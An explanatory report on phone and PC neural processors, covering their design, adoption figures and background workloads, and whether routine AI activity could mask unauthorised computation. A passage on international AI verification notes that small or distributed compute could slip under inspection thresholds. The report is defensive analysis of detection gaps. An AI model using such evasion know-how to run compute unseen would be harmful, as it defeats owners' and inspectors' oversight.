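# Always-on neural processors in phones and PCs, and whether routine AI work will hide unauthorised computation

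## What is a neural processor, and how could routine AI work hide unauthorised computation?

A neural processor, or neural processing unit (NPU), is a section of a phone's or PC's main chip that multiplies matrices quickly and uses little power. Running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. Apple put a neural processor in the iPhone in 2017, and Qualcomm, Intel and AMD now build them into their chips. Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows machine that Microsoft introduced in 2024, must have an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second, according to Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows*.

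Neural processors do some work that the user asked for, such as blurring the background of a video call. They also do background computation, which the user has not just requested and usually does not see, such as indexing files so that a search can match their meaning. If a device does a lot of background computation, unauthorised computation might run alongside it and look like part of it. Unauthorised computation is work run on a device without the permission of whoever is entitled to give it. The familiar case is cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on another person's machine.

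### One small matrix multiplication

A trained neural network is, in storage, a large set of numbers called weights. Inference means running the trained network to get an output, as opposed to training it, which means finding the weights. Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, explain the arithmetic with a single layer that has three inputs and two neurons. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the first neuron's weights are 2, 1 and 1, and the second neuron's are 1, 1 and −2. Each neuron multiplies every input by its own weight and adds up the results:

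- first neuron: (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (3 × 1) = 7
- second neuron: (1 × 1) + (2 × 1) + (3 × −2) = −3

That takes six multiplications, with the products added in two groups of three, which is the same as multiplying a row of three numbers by a 3 × 2 matrix. A simple function then adjusts each result (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and 7 and 0 go on to the next layer.

A CPU, the general-purpose processor, does this one step at a time. It reads an input and a weight from registers, the small stores beside its arithmetic circuits, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total and writes the total back. Because the next instruction could be anything, the chip spends energy on registers and control at every step. A GPU, the graphics processor, does many such steps at once, but Sato and Young note that it also often reads several registers for each operation.

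A neural processor can instead lay the six weights out in a grid of six multipliers, three rows by two columns, and keep them there. The input 1 enters the top row, where it is multiplied by the weight 2, then moves sideways and is multiplied by the weight 1. The products pass down to the second row, which adds its own products for the input 2, and the totals pass to the last row, which does the same for the last input. The first column's total goes from 2 to 4 to 7, and the second's from 1 to 3 to −3. The chip reads each input once and uses it twice, without sending any intermediate total back to a register. Engineers call this a systolic array because data moves through it in waves, like blood pumped by the heart.

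An example this small needs three input reads instead of six. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a data-centre chip, had a 256 × 256 grid, so each read served 256 multiplications. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025) describes phone NPUs as usually following the same design, in which the weights stay in place while the inputs move past them.

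This design makes the chip inflexible. The grid works on blocks of a fixed size, 32 × 32 in one common format, and software pads anything smaller. The example layer would fill 6 of 1,024 places. A second, more general unit handles everything other than matrix multiplication, but it is weak. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the matrix unit of one Qualcomm chip at over 300 times the speed of a single thread on the general unit. Programs with many branches or irregular memory access gain little from such a processor.

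### Peak speed and time spent busy

Manufacturers advertise neural processors in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* (2024) gives the formula:

TOPS = 2 × number of multiply-accumulate units × clock frequency ÷ 1 trillion

The factor of 2 is there because each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, normally on 8-bit integers. Intel's *Lunar Lake AI Hardware Accelerators* (2024) gives this calculation for two laptop chips. The older chip has 4,096 units running at 1.4 GHz, for a total of 11.5 TOPS. The newer one has about three times as many units running at 1.95 GHz, for a total of 48 TOPS.

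These figures are upper limits, and Bamberg, Minnella and colleagues (2025) write in *eIQ Neutron*, a paper on a commercial NPU design, that peak TOPS "poorly reflects real-world performance". For example, a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its input is a single row of numbers. Hao and colleagues point out that in a block built for 32 rows, the other 31 hold nothing useful. The NPU is sometimes slower than the CPU. Li, Qi and Chen (2026), in *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*, tested a phone chip whose CPU processed prompts up to 1.6 times as fast as its NPU.

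Duty cycle is the share of time a processor is busy. An NPU that works for thirty seconds of every minute has a duty cycle of 50%. An NPU can be busy all day and still do a small fraction of the arithmetic its TOPS figure implies, so a reading of "80%" on a system monitor is a poor guide to how much computation took place.

An on-device model is an AI model that a phone or PC stores and runs itself, without sending data to a server. The device's memory limits the model's size. According to Microsoft, NPUs run small language models, while large ones still run in the cloud.

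### Two idle laptops

In 2015, if a laptop's fan started while nobody was using it, the owner had some reason to check, since the fan meant that the CPU or graphics chip was working hard enough to get hot. The cause was usually innocent, such as an update or a virus scan, but these eventually finished and could generally be identified in the list of running programs. If the fan ran for days and the list showed no such cause, the owner had fair reason to suspect malware.

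People still have that expectation of CPUs. *High CPU usage* (Hamid, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, described a PC whose CPU usage was stuck at 90–100% with no demanding programs running. The first reply treated this as a fault and explained how to find the process responsible.

By 2025, laptop owners had begun to report neural processors (NPUs) that were busy for no visible reason. Stubkjaer (2025), in *NPU almost always active after bootup. Copilot+ pc with Qualcom processor*, reported NPU use swinging between 0 and 80%, active half the time, with no application open and the CPU at 1%. The question went unanswered for almost seven months, until another user with the same symptoms replied that the cause on their machine had been Windows indexing the files on the drive, which took a couple of months.

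In a thread on the forum of the laptop maker Framework, *Near Constant NPU Use FW 13 / AMD AI 9 HX 370*, an owner reported 60–95% NPU use on an idle machine, which had not stopped after half an hour. The owner found a likely cause in the process list, several copies of "WorkloadsSessionHost", which explained little. Another participant stopped the NPU activity by disabling a Windows service, without knowing what else that would switch off.

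Nothing in either thread points to malware. Unlike in 2015, however, harmless activity can now last for months, and these owners had no easy way to tell it from unauthorised computation.

### The argument in four steps

The worry is that what happened to these few owners will become normal for everyone, and that someone will exploit it. The argument has four steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

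1. Neural processors become common. The evidence here is a count of devices in use. Sales figures run ahead of that count, because people keep old machines for years. The count also needs a minimum speed, or at least a stated one: Intel's first NPU design, from 2018, peaked at 0.5 TOPS and its 2024 design at 48, and both are neural processors.

2. Legitimate software keeps them busy in the background. To show this, somebody would have to record duty cycles on many ordinary devices over days or weeks, and note which program caused the activity. Forum posts cannot do that job, since hardly anyone writes in about an NPU that behaves as expected. There is also evidence the other way. Intel's *Why the Task Manager Is Showing No Activity on Neural Processing Unit*, a support article last reviewed in May 2024, answers the opposite complaint: many applications do not use the NPU, and those that do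 may not use it all the time. Stubkjaer's own web searches turned up only people whose NPU sat at zero. And *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) describes phone NPUs as often idle even while a language model is running.

3. People and detectors stop treating unexplained activity as suspicious. For people, the evidence would be surveys or experiments on what owners do when they notice it. The threads above prove that some still ask, but anyone who saw the same graph and shrugged left no trace. Detectors do not grow complacent by themselves. Somebody has to raise an alarm threshold, or retrain the software on busier machines, usually to keep down the false alarm rate (the share of legitimate activity that it wrongly flags). So the evidence would be a record of such changes. A security product that never watched the NPU has no threshold to raise.

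4. Unauthorised work of similar size passes unnoticed. This calls for a test: plant a known unauthorised job on machines that are already doing ordinary background AI work, and count how often anyone or anything catches it at a tolerable false alarm rate. The words "of similar size" matter a good deal. Ten extra minutes in a night of indexing is a different proposition from an NPU running flat out until morning. The work must also be of the right kind. A job that is not mostly matrix arithmetic would do better on the CPU or GPU, and on the CPU at least, Hamid's exchange suggests that unexplained load still looks like a fault.

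Any step in the chain can fail. Even if neural processors were everywhere and constantly busy, the fourth step would fail if the operating system kept a reliable record of which program ran what. The fourth step can also happen without the second and third, because unauthorised work can run unseen on an otherwise idle neural processor if nobody monitors it. A quieter baseline (the level and pattern of computation a device shows in ordinary use) would not help in that case.

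### Three observers

Unauthorised computation might go unnoticed by some parties but not others. Suppose someone installs a program on a laptop without permission, and it runs a small language model on the NPU from two to four every morning to answer strangers' queries for money. Three parties might in principle notice, and they see different signals.

An owner might notice unauthorised computation from heat, fan noise or a drained battery, or by checking a system monitor. The physical signs come from power use, and neural processors are designed to use little power, so the signs that gave away the 2015 laptop may be faint here. They may still be present, since Li and colleagues found that shifting more of a language model's work to the NPU raised energy use by up to 51%. But if the work runs at three in the morning, the owner will probably be asleep. Windows Central's *Windows 11 Task Manager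 is finally getting deeper insights into NPU usage* describes the Task Manager's view of the NPU, on its Performance tab, as fairly basic for the first two years of Copilot+ PCs. The update of June 9, 2026 added NPU monitoring on supported machines, according to TechRepublic's *Windows 11 June Update Adds NPU Monitoring for AI PCs* (2026). An owner still has to open Task Manager and know what the names in it mean.

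The operating system and any security software running on it are much better placed to detect such activity. They run overnight and help manage the channels through which work reaches the NPU. Intel's datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors (2026) describes a small controller on the NPU that receives all communication from the rest of the computer and manages the job queues. Intel's overview of its NPU also describes hardware that keeps different programs' work separate for security. In principle, then, something on the machine can detect when a new program starts submitting jobs at night. The open problem is attribution, which means tracing the activity to the program and the party that caused it. A process name such as WorkloadsSessionHost is not enough to identify them if that process does work for other software.

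The third observer is an outside inspector, either a government body or an independent agency, that checks for AI computation prohibited by law or treaty. No such inspection regime exists yet for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what one could use: security features inside AI chips, power sensors, taps on the links between chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The proposals cover the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They deliberately exclude smaller computation, partly because checking it could mean intruding on consumer hardware and partly because it would take more precise methods. Inspection tends to rely on sampling and approximation, so a small violation can be lost in statistical noise.

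This inspector never suspected the laptop in the example, so a rising baseline on it changes nothing. A very large number of such machines working together might matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the related possibility of a large training run split across many small, innocuous-looking data centres, and suggests that the threshold below which hardware is exempt may have to be conservative.

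AI models have been trained over the internet, but only on a small scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation that went into the biggest models of the time. The computation in these runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI still thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. These projects relied on willing participants, not on neural processors used without their owners' consent.

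## How many phones and PCs now have a neural processor?

Around half of the PCs sold in 2026 probably have a neural processor, but only about a fifth of the PCs in use do. The first estimate is based on a few companies' sales and on forecasts that analysts have revised heavily, and the second on a simple calculation. Phones have had neural processors for longer, though only some phones can run generative models, which produce text or images.

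### Phones

Apple introduced its neural processor, the Neural Engine, with the iPhone 8 and iPhone X in September 2017. Huawei launched the Mate 10, an Android phone with a neural processor, the following month, and Qualcomm, Samsung and MediaTek later added similar units to their phone chips. Early neural processors did jobs such as recognising faces and objects in photographs. A language model needs far more memory than those jobs, so many phones with a neural processor cannot run one.

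Market researchers therefore count "GenAI-capable" phones, a narrower group. These made up 36% of global shipments in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026). Counterpoint forecasts a share of 45% for 2026 and 52% for 2027. It also expects total phone shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026, to 1.08 billion, the lowest on record. These figures imply shipments of about 450 million capable phones in 2025 and 490 million in 2026, an increase of only about 8%. Most of the rise in their share comes from falling shipments of other phones. The decline is among cheaper phones, while the memory needed to hold a model's weights keeps capable phones above $400 wholesale.

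Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025) dated the first generative-AI phones to late 2023 and projected that cumulative shipments would reach a billion by the third quarter of 2026. None of these phones is more than about three years old, so most are probably still in use. Another 250 million or more people had received some generative features through a software update to phones they already owned. But Counterpoint sees "a clear gap" between the number of phones that can run these features and the number whose owners regularly use them.

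### PCs, and a forecast that shrank

Macs have had neural processors since 2020, when Apple began replacing Intel's chips with its own. Windows laptops followed in 2023. Microsoft's 40-TOPS minimum arrived with the first Copilot+ PCs on June 18, 2024. Copilot+ PCs also need 16 GB of memory and solid-state storage, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is now letting Nvidia GPUs run local AI features* (2026). Of the two Intel laptop chips described earlier, rated at 11.5 and 48 TOPS, only the second meets the 40-TOPS minimum.

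The most quoted figures for AI PCs come from Gartner, a market research firm. In September 2024, it forecast that AI PCs would make up 43% of PC shipments in 2025, or 114 million machines (Gartner, 2024). In August 2025, it cut the forecast to 31%, or 78 million, and blamed tariffs and buyers' uncertainty (Gartner, 2025). It also put the 2024 share at 15.6% and forecast 54.7% for 2026.

Even the 31% forecast may be slightly too high, because the PC market then grew faster than expected. Gartner (2026) reported in January that companies had shipped about 270 million PCs in 2025, on a preliminary count. If 78 million of those were AI PCs, the share was 29%.

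The forecast for 2026 is less certain. In February, Gartner (2026) wrote that rising prices would delay "the projected 50% market penetration of AI PCs until 2028", but did not define market penetration. If it meant the share of new PCs, Gartner had abandoned its forecast of 55% for 2026, but the two forecasts are compatible if it meant the share of PCs in use.

Some actual figures for 2026 exist, but each covers only part of the market. *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026) reports that AI PCs were nearly 60% of HP's shipments in the quarter that ended on October 31. HP had aimed for 50%, and expects the share to keep rising in its next financial year. According to *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft's head of Windows said in October that over 40% of the laptops being built for business were Copilot+ PCs.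 Microsoft's figure usefully counts only machines that meet a stated minimum speed, but it leaves out consumer laptops and all desktops. Together, the two figures make it plausible that around half of all new PCs in 2026 are AI PCs.

### What counts as an AI PC

Gartner counts any PC with a neural processor as an AI PC, including Macs, and sets no minimum speed. Apple shipped 22.5 million Macs in 2024 and 24.8 million in 2025, by Gartner's preliminary count. Nearly all of these should be among Gartner's AI PCs, because Apple had stopped selling Intel models by then. If all of them were, Macs made up about 59% of the world's AI PCs in 2024 and 32% in 2025, and the share of other PCs with a neural processor was only about 7% in 2024 and 22% in 2025.

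Gartner's figure for 2023 was 21.5 million AI PCs, about as many as the Macs Apple shipped in 2024, so most of the AI PCs in 2023 were probably Macs. Neural processors were rare in Windows machines until 2025.

Setting a minimum speed can change the count considerably. Apple rates the neural processor in its M4 chip, from 2024, at 38 TOPS, so a 40-TOPS minimum would exclude every M4 Mac. That minimum is useful for deciding which machines can run Windows features smoothly, but less useful for counting machines that could do unauthorised work, because a slower processor can still finish a job that is left to run overnight.

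Counterpoint Research sorts laptops differently, into "AI basic", "AI-advanced" and "AI-capable", with the AI-capable ones relying on powerful GPUs. It put AI-advanced machines at 39% of shipments in 2025 and forecast 59% for 2026. This category is larger than Gartner's in both years, even though Gartner's includes basic machines and Counterpoint's excludes them, so the two firms' figures should not go into the same trend line. Counterpoint's forecast also dates from 2025 and has the share and the number of machines both rising by about half, which would require a level total market, but the market did not stay level.

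### From machines sold to machines in use

The following hypothetical example converts shipment shares into a share of PCs in use. It starts with 1,000 PCs, none of which has a neural processor at the end of 2023. Each year the owners replace the oldest 200, and the new ones have neural processors in the proportions Gartner gave in 2025, rounded to whole percentages.

| Year | Share of new PCs with an NPU | New PCs with an NPU | PCs in use with an NPU |
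|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16% | 32 | 32 (3%) |
| 2025 | 31% | 62 | 94 (9%) |
| 2026 | 55% | 110 | 204 (20%) |

Over these three years no owner replaces a PC that already has a neural processor, so the share of PCs in use that have one is the sum of each year's share of sales, divided by five. By the end of 2026 most new PCs have a neural processor, but only a fifth of the PCs in use do. If every PC sold from January 2027 had one, that fifth would rise to 40% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

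The result depends on how long people keep their machines. Gartner expected PC lifetimes to grow by 15% for businesses and 20% for consumers by the end of 2026. If the owners in the example start keeping machines for six years instead of five in 2026, they buy 167 that year instead of 200, and the share in use is 19% at the end of the year.

The example starts from zero, so it leaves out the Macs and the few Windows machines that already had neural processors, which would raise the result by several points. It also assumes that Gartner's forecast for 2026 is correct. Still, the shipment figures support the same conclusion. Gartner's numbers for 2023 to 2025 add up to about 137 million AI PCs, which is half the number of PCs that companies shipped in 2025 alone.

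An average like this also hides large differences between groups of machines. A company that bought all its laptops in 2026 may have a neural processor in nearly every one, while a school with six-year-old Windows PCs has none. Whether neural processor activity is ordinary therefore depends on which machines a detector monitors.

### The 2026 slump

PC shipments fell in 2026, mainly because memory became expensive. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) puts third-quarter shipments at 62.7 million, down 20.1% from a year earlier. Gartner's estimate for the same quarter is lower, at 55.4 million, down 22.4%, as Gibson (2026) reports in *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels*. Kang (2026), in *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*, forecasts a 27% fall for the fourth quarter.

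IDC attributes the high prices to the construction of AI data centres. It says sellers stocked up early in the year to get ahead of the increases, so they needed to order less later. After the first quarter, IDC forecast that the annual decline would not reach 20% until the fourth quarter. It also expected average PC prices to rise 18.3% over the year, with no real relief from the memory shortage before the end of 2027.

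The slump has two opposite effects on the spread of neural processors. Expensive memory affects cheap machines most, and Gartner expects PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028. Premium models are more likely to have a fast neural processor, so the share of new machines that have one can rise. But owners are also putting off replacing their machines, which slows the spread among machines in use.

AI PCs roughly doubled as a share of HP's shipments, but their number grew much less because HP shipped fewer PCs overall. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, they made up a little over a quarter of HP's shipments, according to Counterpoint Research. *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that HP's PC shipments fell 29% in the quarter when AI PCs approached 60% of them. For every 100 PCs HP had shipped a year earlier, it now shipped 71, of which about 42 were AI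 PCs.

### AI features without a neural processor

Microsoft initially limited Windows' local AI features to PCs with a neural processor, but it loosened this requirement in 2026. In June, TechSpot reports, it let developers run its language-model functions on ordinary Windows 11 PCs with an Nvidia graphics card from the RTX 30 series or newer that has at least 6 GB of memory. Windows Update can download the small language model, Phi Silica, when an app needs it, and the app can then summarise or rewrite text on the PC.

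This change is limited so far. Microsoft labels it experimental and it covers only text functions, so an owner would notice nothing until a developer released an app that used it. But Nvidia has sold RTX 30 cards since 2020, so many of these machines are older than the Copilot+ label. As with the phone updates, software can add existing devices to the total, and shipment figures would not show the increase.

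Microsoft was also using the Copilot+ name less. *Windows 11 is entering a new era of local AI processing* (Huculak, 2026) reports that Microsoft left the name off two new Surface computers in September 2026, although both met the requirements. The 40-TOPS requirement stayed in place. Counting PCs by the label rather than by their hardware would therefore miss those two machines.

In October Microsoft opened orders for Windows PCs built on Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, from its own Surface line and from Dell, HP, Lenovo, Asus and MSI. Millward still calls them Copilot+ PCs, so they have a 40-TOPS neural processor if the label keeps its 2024 meaning. Microsoft says that its Surface Laptop Ultra, which starts at $2,599, has 128 GB of memory and can run models with more than 120 billion parameters (the weights and similar numbers that a model learns). Microsoft describes NPUs as running much smaller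 models, and RTX is Nvidia's brand for graphics processors, so the GPU presumably does most of the computation for models this large. At that price these laptops will add little to the number of AI PCs, but each can do much more unauthorised work than a thin laptop with only an NPU.

### Which number to use

It is better to count devices that run AI locally on any chip than to count only those with a neural processor (NPU). An NPU count includes machines whose NPU sits idle and leaves out gaming PCs that run language models on their graphics cards. Unauthorised work can also use whichever chip is fastest or least watched, so a baseline drawn from the NPU alone would cover only part of the machine.

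The type of chip still matters because it affects power use. According to TechSpot, GPUs often do more AI work per second than today's NPUs but typically draw more power, so an owner is more likely to notice a graphics card running all night than an NPU. A good count would record how often each device runs models and on which chip.

Microsoft sees more than 2 trillion inferences a month running locally, according to Millward, for search, imaging, video calls and other uses. The figure is a poor guide to how busy each machine is, since one inference can take very little computation. If software that blurs the background of a video call runs its model once per frame, at 30 frames a second, an hour-long call takes 108,000 inferences. About 18.5 million hours of such calls a month, or 37 minutes on each of 30 million PCs, would account for all 2 trillion.

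## What do neural processors do when the user has asked for nothing?

Neural processors probably do nothing for most of the day. Phones run some AI continuously, such as listening for "Hey Siri", but a smaller and simpler chip usually handles it. The neural processor works in bursts, for example when a file changes or a call comes in. The main exception is a long job such as indexing all the files on a new PC. A few owners have also reported activity that lasted for weeks or had no obvious cause. Nobody appears to have published measurements from many ordinary devices, so this answer rests on manufacturers' descriptions of their software and scattered reports from users.

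### Four patterns of background work

The table sorts background work by what starts it. The duty cycles are for the neural processor only and are estimates based on how each feature works, not measurements.

| Pattern | Examples | Trigger | Chip | Likely NPU duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous sensing | Wake words, music recognition | None; it runs whenever the phone is on | Small low-power processor | Near zero |
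| Long one-off job | First indexing of files | A new PC or a large batch of new files | NPU and CPU | High for hours, occasionally for weeks |
| Periodic job | Screen snapshots, overnight learning | A timer, or the phone being idle and charging | NPU for snapshots; often the CPU for learning | Perhaps 10–40% while snapshots are running |
| Event-driven job | Scam detection, message suggestions, indexing a changed file | A call, a message or a saved file | NPU, CPU or GPU | A few percent over a day |

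Continuous sensing is older than the neural processor. On the iPhone 6, from 2014, "Hey Siri" worked only while the phone was charging, according to Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri*. It has worked at any time since the iPhone 6S, which came out in 2015, two years before Apple's first neural processor. Apple gave the job of listening to a small auxiliary chip, the Always On Processor. Apple's *Hey Siri* explains that the main processor would otherwise have had to run all day to catch one phrase.

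Google's Pixel phones recognise music in a similar way. *Now Playing* (Agüera y Arcas, Gfeller and colleagues, 2017) describes a small music detector that runs constantly on a digital signal processor, a chip that handles sound and similar data. When the detector is confident that music is playing, it wakes the main processor, which compares a few seconds of audio with stored fingerprints of tens of thousands of songs. The whole system uses less than 1% of the battery a day on average. Newer phones may divide the work differently, but designers still have a strong reason to keep the constantly running part as small as possible, because it uses battery. Such a small workload would do little to hide a large unauthorised job on the neural processor.

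Indexing is the best-documented long job. A traditional index records which words each file contains. For a semantic index, a model turns each file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Files on related subjects get similar numbers, so a search for pasta can also find lasagna. The model has to run on every supported document and picture, which is a lot of work on a full drive. Microsoft's *Previewing improved Windows Search on Copilot+ PCs* (2025) credits the NPU with the improvements to search. Microsoft's *Search indexing in Windows* says that Copilot+ PCs do semantic indexing by default and recommends plugging the machine in for the first run.

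Microsoft says the first indexing of a Windows PC can take up to a couple of hours. After that, Windows processes only files that have changed. If semantic indexing takes about as long, a new laptop's NPU would be busy for the first couple of hours and then briefly whenever the owner saves a document. A detector calibrated on the laptop's first day would then have too high a baseline for normal activity.

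The clearest example of a periodic job is Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable history of what has appeared on the screen. Once the user opts in, it saves a snapshot every few seconds and whenever the content of the active window changes, according to Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall*. An older version of Microsoft's *Manage Recall* gave the interval as five seconds. Windows Central's *How does Windows Recall work* describes several small models that analyse the snapshots on the NPU, including one that reads text and one that divides the screen into regions. The NPU also helps filter out snapshots that seem to contain sensitive information, such as passwords.

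Recall's duty cycle on the NPU depends on how long each snapshot takes to analyse. If Recall takes a snapshot every five seconds during eight hours of laptop use, it takes 5,760 in total. At half a second of NPU time each, the analysis takes 48 minutes, or 10% of the eight hours. At two seconds each, it takes 3.2 hours, or 40%. The half-second and two-second analysis times are guesses, and the real total would be lower because Recall skips a snapshot when the screen has not changed.

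Once the owner walks away and the screen stays still, Recall has nothing new to analyse, so its activity can't hide a program that runs from two to four in the morning. It also can't hide one on most company laptops. The current version of Microsoft's *Manage Recall* says that Windows removes the feature from managed devices unless an administrator allows it, and even then each user has to opt in.

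Other periodic work also runs at night. Google's Gboard keyboard trains small models on what people type, but only when the phone is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Google announced this in 2017, when most Android phones had no neural processor, so the training must usually have run on other chips at first. An intruder would choose the same conditions, because the battery does not drain while the phone is charging and the owner is probably asleep.

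Event-driven work is short. Pixel phones can use an on-device model to check a call for signs of a scam, and the work ends when the call does. They can also suggest a detail, such as a booking, when somebody asks about it in a message. On a PC, any program can cause a similar burst of work by using Windows to summarise text.

Together, these patterns do not keep a neural processor busy all day. If Recall is on and each snapshot takes half a second of NPU time, the laptop in the example would use its NPU for about an hour a day after the first indexing, nearly all of it while the owner was at the keyboard. With Recall off, it might use the NPU for a few minutes a day, plus the length of any video calls.

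### Laptops that stayed busy

Some owners have seen far more activity than that. Their reports are anecdotes, but a few include enough detail to suggest a cause.

The most useful explanation is in the thread that Stubkjaer started in April 2025, where another user blamed file indexing for a couple of months of NPU activity. That user had copied over 50 GB of files from an older laptop, and the NPU ran close to 100% most of the time. The user added that pausing indexing, which Windows has a button for, should lower the NPU load if indexing is the cause.

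A couple of months is far longer than the couple of hours Microsoft expects indexing to take. If the laptop was on for eight hours a day, 60 days comes to 480 hours, 240 times Microsoft's figure. The user found source code particularly awkward to index, and Microsoft warns that code makes an index much larger. But Microsoft's list of file types for semantic indexing covers ordinary documents and pictures, not source code, so code should mainly have slowed the traditional index, which does not need an NPU. The documents and pictures in the 50 GB may have been enough to cause the delay, or indexing may have had a fault, but nobody in the thread found the cause.

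Other reports point to a Windows component called WSAIFabricSvc, short for Windows AI Fabric Service. According to Weekly Dynamo's blog post *WorkloadsSessionHost Fixes for AI Workloads in AEC Systems* (2025), the service starts when a program calls one of Windows' AI functions, then launches several processes, all named WorkloadsSessionHost. The blogger was baffled by these processes until discovering that their own AI tests had triggered them.

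In the Framework forum thread *Near Constant NPU Use FW 13 / AMD AI 9 HX 370*, one participant disabled this service to stop the activity. A Framework desktop owner had tried changing the settings for Copilot, search and diagnostic data. NPU use dropped to zero for a while, then climbed back to 100%.

In *New WorkloadsSessionHost Processes consuming RAM*, a forum thread from May and June 2025, Yaemish reported that the NPU on an Asus laptop was active with Recall switched off. The WorkloadsSessionHost processes had appeared after a Windows update in May and disappeared when Yaemish removed the update. Another participant saw constant NPU use of 60% with only Firefox open. That laptop's battery life had fallen from 10–12 hours to about three, so its average power draw had at least tripled. Switching off Click to Do, a feature that suggests actions for text and pictures on the screen, made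 no difference. After the participant disabled the WSAIFabricSvc service, the NPU went idle and Windows estimated ten hours of battery life from a 79% charge.

These experiments only partly narrow down the cause, because disabling the service stops every feature that depends on it. MSI, a laptop maker, lists Copilot, Recall, Live Captions, semantic search and image recognition among those features. The result therefore suggests that the work went through Windows' own AI software, but it doesn't show which feature or program started it. All of these owners may have been watching a first indexing run that began after an update. Pausing indexing alone would have tested that, but nobody in the Framework or Asus threads reported trying it.

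A WorkloadsSessionHost process is also poor evidence that the NPU is busy. MSI explains that several of these processes may stay open to keep AI models in memory so that the models can start quickly. Arneson (2026), in *WorkloadsSessionHost using 4GB RAM on Copilot+ PC*, counted 14 of them at startup, using 3 to 4 GB of memory, on a PC whose owner used none of the AI features. The complaint was about memory and did not mention NPU load. Such a list shows the owner that models are loaded, but the owner needs the NPU graph to find out whether they are running.

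Battery drain can also be a misleading sign of computation. Microsoft's *January 13, 2026—KB5074109 (OS Builds 26200.7623 and 26100.7623)* (2026), the notes for a Windows update, lists a fix for a fault that could keep devices with an NPU powered on when idle. A powered-on device can drain its battery without computing anything. The fault may explain some complaints about battery life, though it would not by itself explain a graph showing 60% use.

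Owners may be unable to switch off Windows' own work, which would make it harder to look for unauthorised work by the obvious method of stopping everything legitimate and seeing what is left. Arneson had disabled WSAIFabricSvc, but it still started. A Microsoft moderator replied that Windows treats this software as a core component and can sometimes re-enable it or bypass the setting. In *WorkloadsSessionHost High CPU & RAM Usage* (2025), another user managed to disable the service but said that the PC became slower and less stable.

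The busy machines all ran Windows, but they had chips from Qualcomm, AMD and Intel, so a fault in one company's driver is unlikely to explain all of them. The reports cover only about half a dozen machines, mostly from 2025, while Microsoft says that manufacturers build tens of millions of Copilot+ PCs a year for businesses alone. The reports therefore show that months of unexplained activity can happen, but not how often.

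### Evidence of idle processors

There is also evidence that many NPUs have had too little to do. SemiAccurate's *AI PCs Have Failed Miserably, Can We Just Admit It?* (March 2026), a self-described rant, argued that the interesting uses promised for the NPU had not arrived. Less hostile writers have said something similar. Anderson's *Microsoft's AI Laptop Chip Is Finally Getting Something To Do* (October 2026) makes the point in its title, and Bowden's *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* (2026) describes a period of stagnation. None of the three articles includes measurements.

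Companies' own plans are somewhat better evidence. *Preparing Our PC Fleet for the Future of AI* (2025) reports that Intel, which makes neural processors, had given AI PCs to a quarter of its workforce by August 2025. Intel said it started then mainly because it expected more software to use the GPU or NPU, and buying early would avoid an expensive extra round of replacements later.

A PC can be running AI while its NPU is idle. Some software is not designed to use the NPU. Chrome, for example, runs its built-in language model on the GPU or CPU. Work that developers intend for the NPU can also end up elsewhere. Microsoft's *Task Manager features for visibility into AI workloads* lists checking that a model runs on the intended chip among the uses of the NPU monitoring added in 2026. *Windows 11 Task Manager features for visibility into AI workloads*, a guide to the same tools, explains how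 to spot a job that has fallen back to the CPU or the general part of the GPU.

Measurements from a large fleet would show how common each situation is, and companies can already collect them. Lakeside Software's *Neural Processing Unit (NPU) Assessment User Guide* describes a tool that records the share of time each application spends using the NPU, across all of a company's PCs. To help decide who should get an AI PC next, the tool then estimates how much the same applications would use an NPU on machines that lack one. For example, if a video-call program uses the NPU for 30% of its running time and people without an NPU run it for 1,000 hours, the potential use is 300 hours.

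No company appears to have published fleet-wide figures from this tool or any other. Microsoft's monthly count of local inferences comes closest, but it does not measure how long the processors are busy. A useful dataset would give the duty cycle for each hour of the day and night, and separate work that users had asked for from work they had not. A fleet average would not be enough, because 5% could mean that every laptop was busy for 72 minutes a day, or that one in twenty was busy all day and the rest were idle. In the second case, a newly busy machine would stand out against its own history.

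### What Microsoft's "hybrid intelligence" would change

At an event on October 7, 2026, Microsoft announced a plan to give Windows PCs more AI work. It calls splitting that work between the PC and the cloud "hybrid intelligence". Much of the plan concerns agents, AI programs that carry out a task in many steps, using files and other software. The announcement, reposted on a Windows forum as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, says that agents "can run around the clock", often with nobody watching each step.

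Only part of this had shipped when it was announced. Microsoft Execution Containers became generally available on Windows 11 that day. They restrict which files and networks an agent can reach, which makes agents safer to run but adds little AI computation. The first laptops with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip were due on October 16, and a desktop machine for developers was due in November. Software that decides whether a task should run locally or in the cloud was due in October as an experimental preview, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026).

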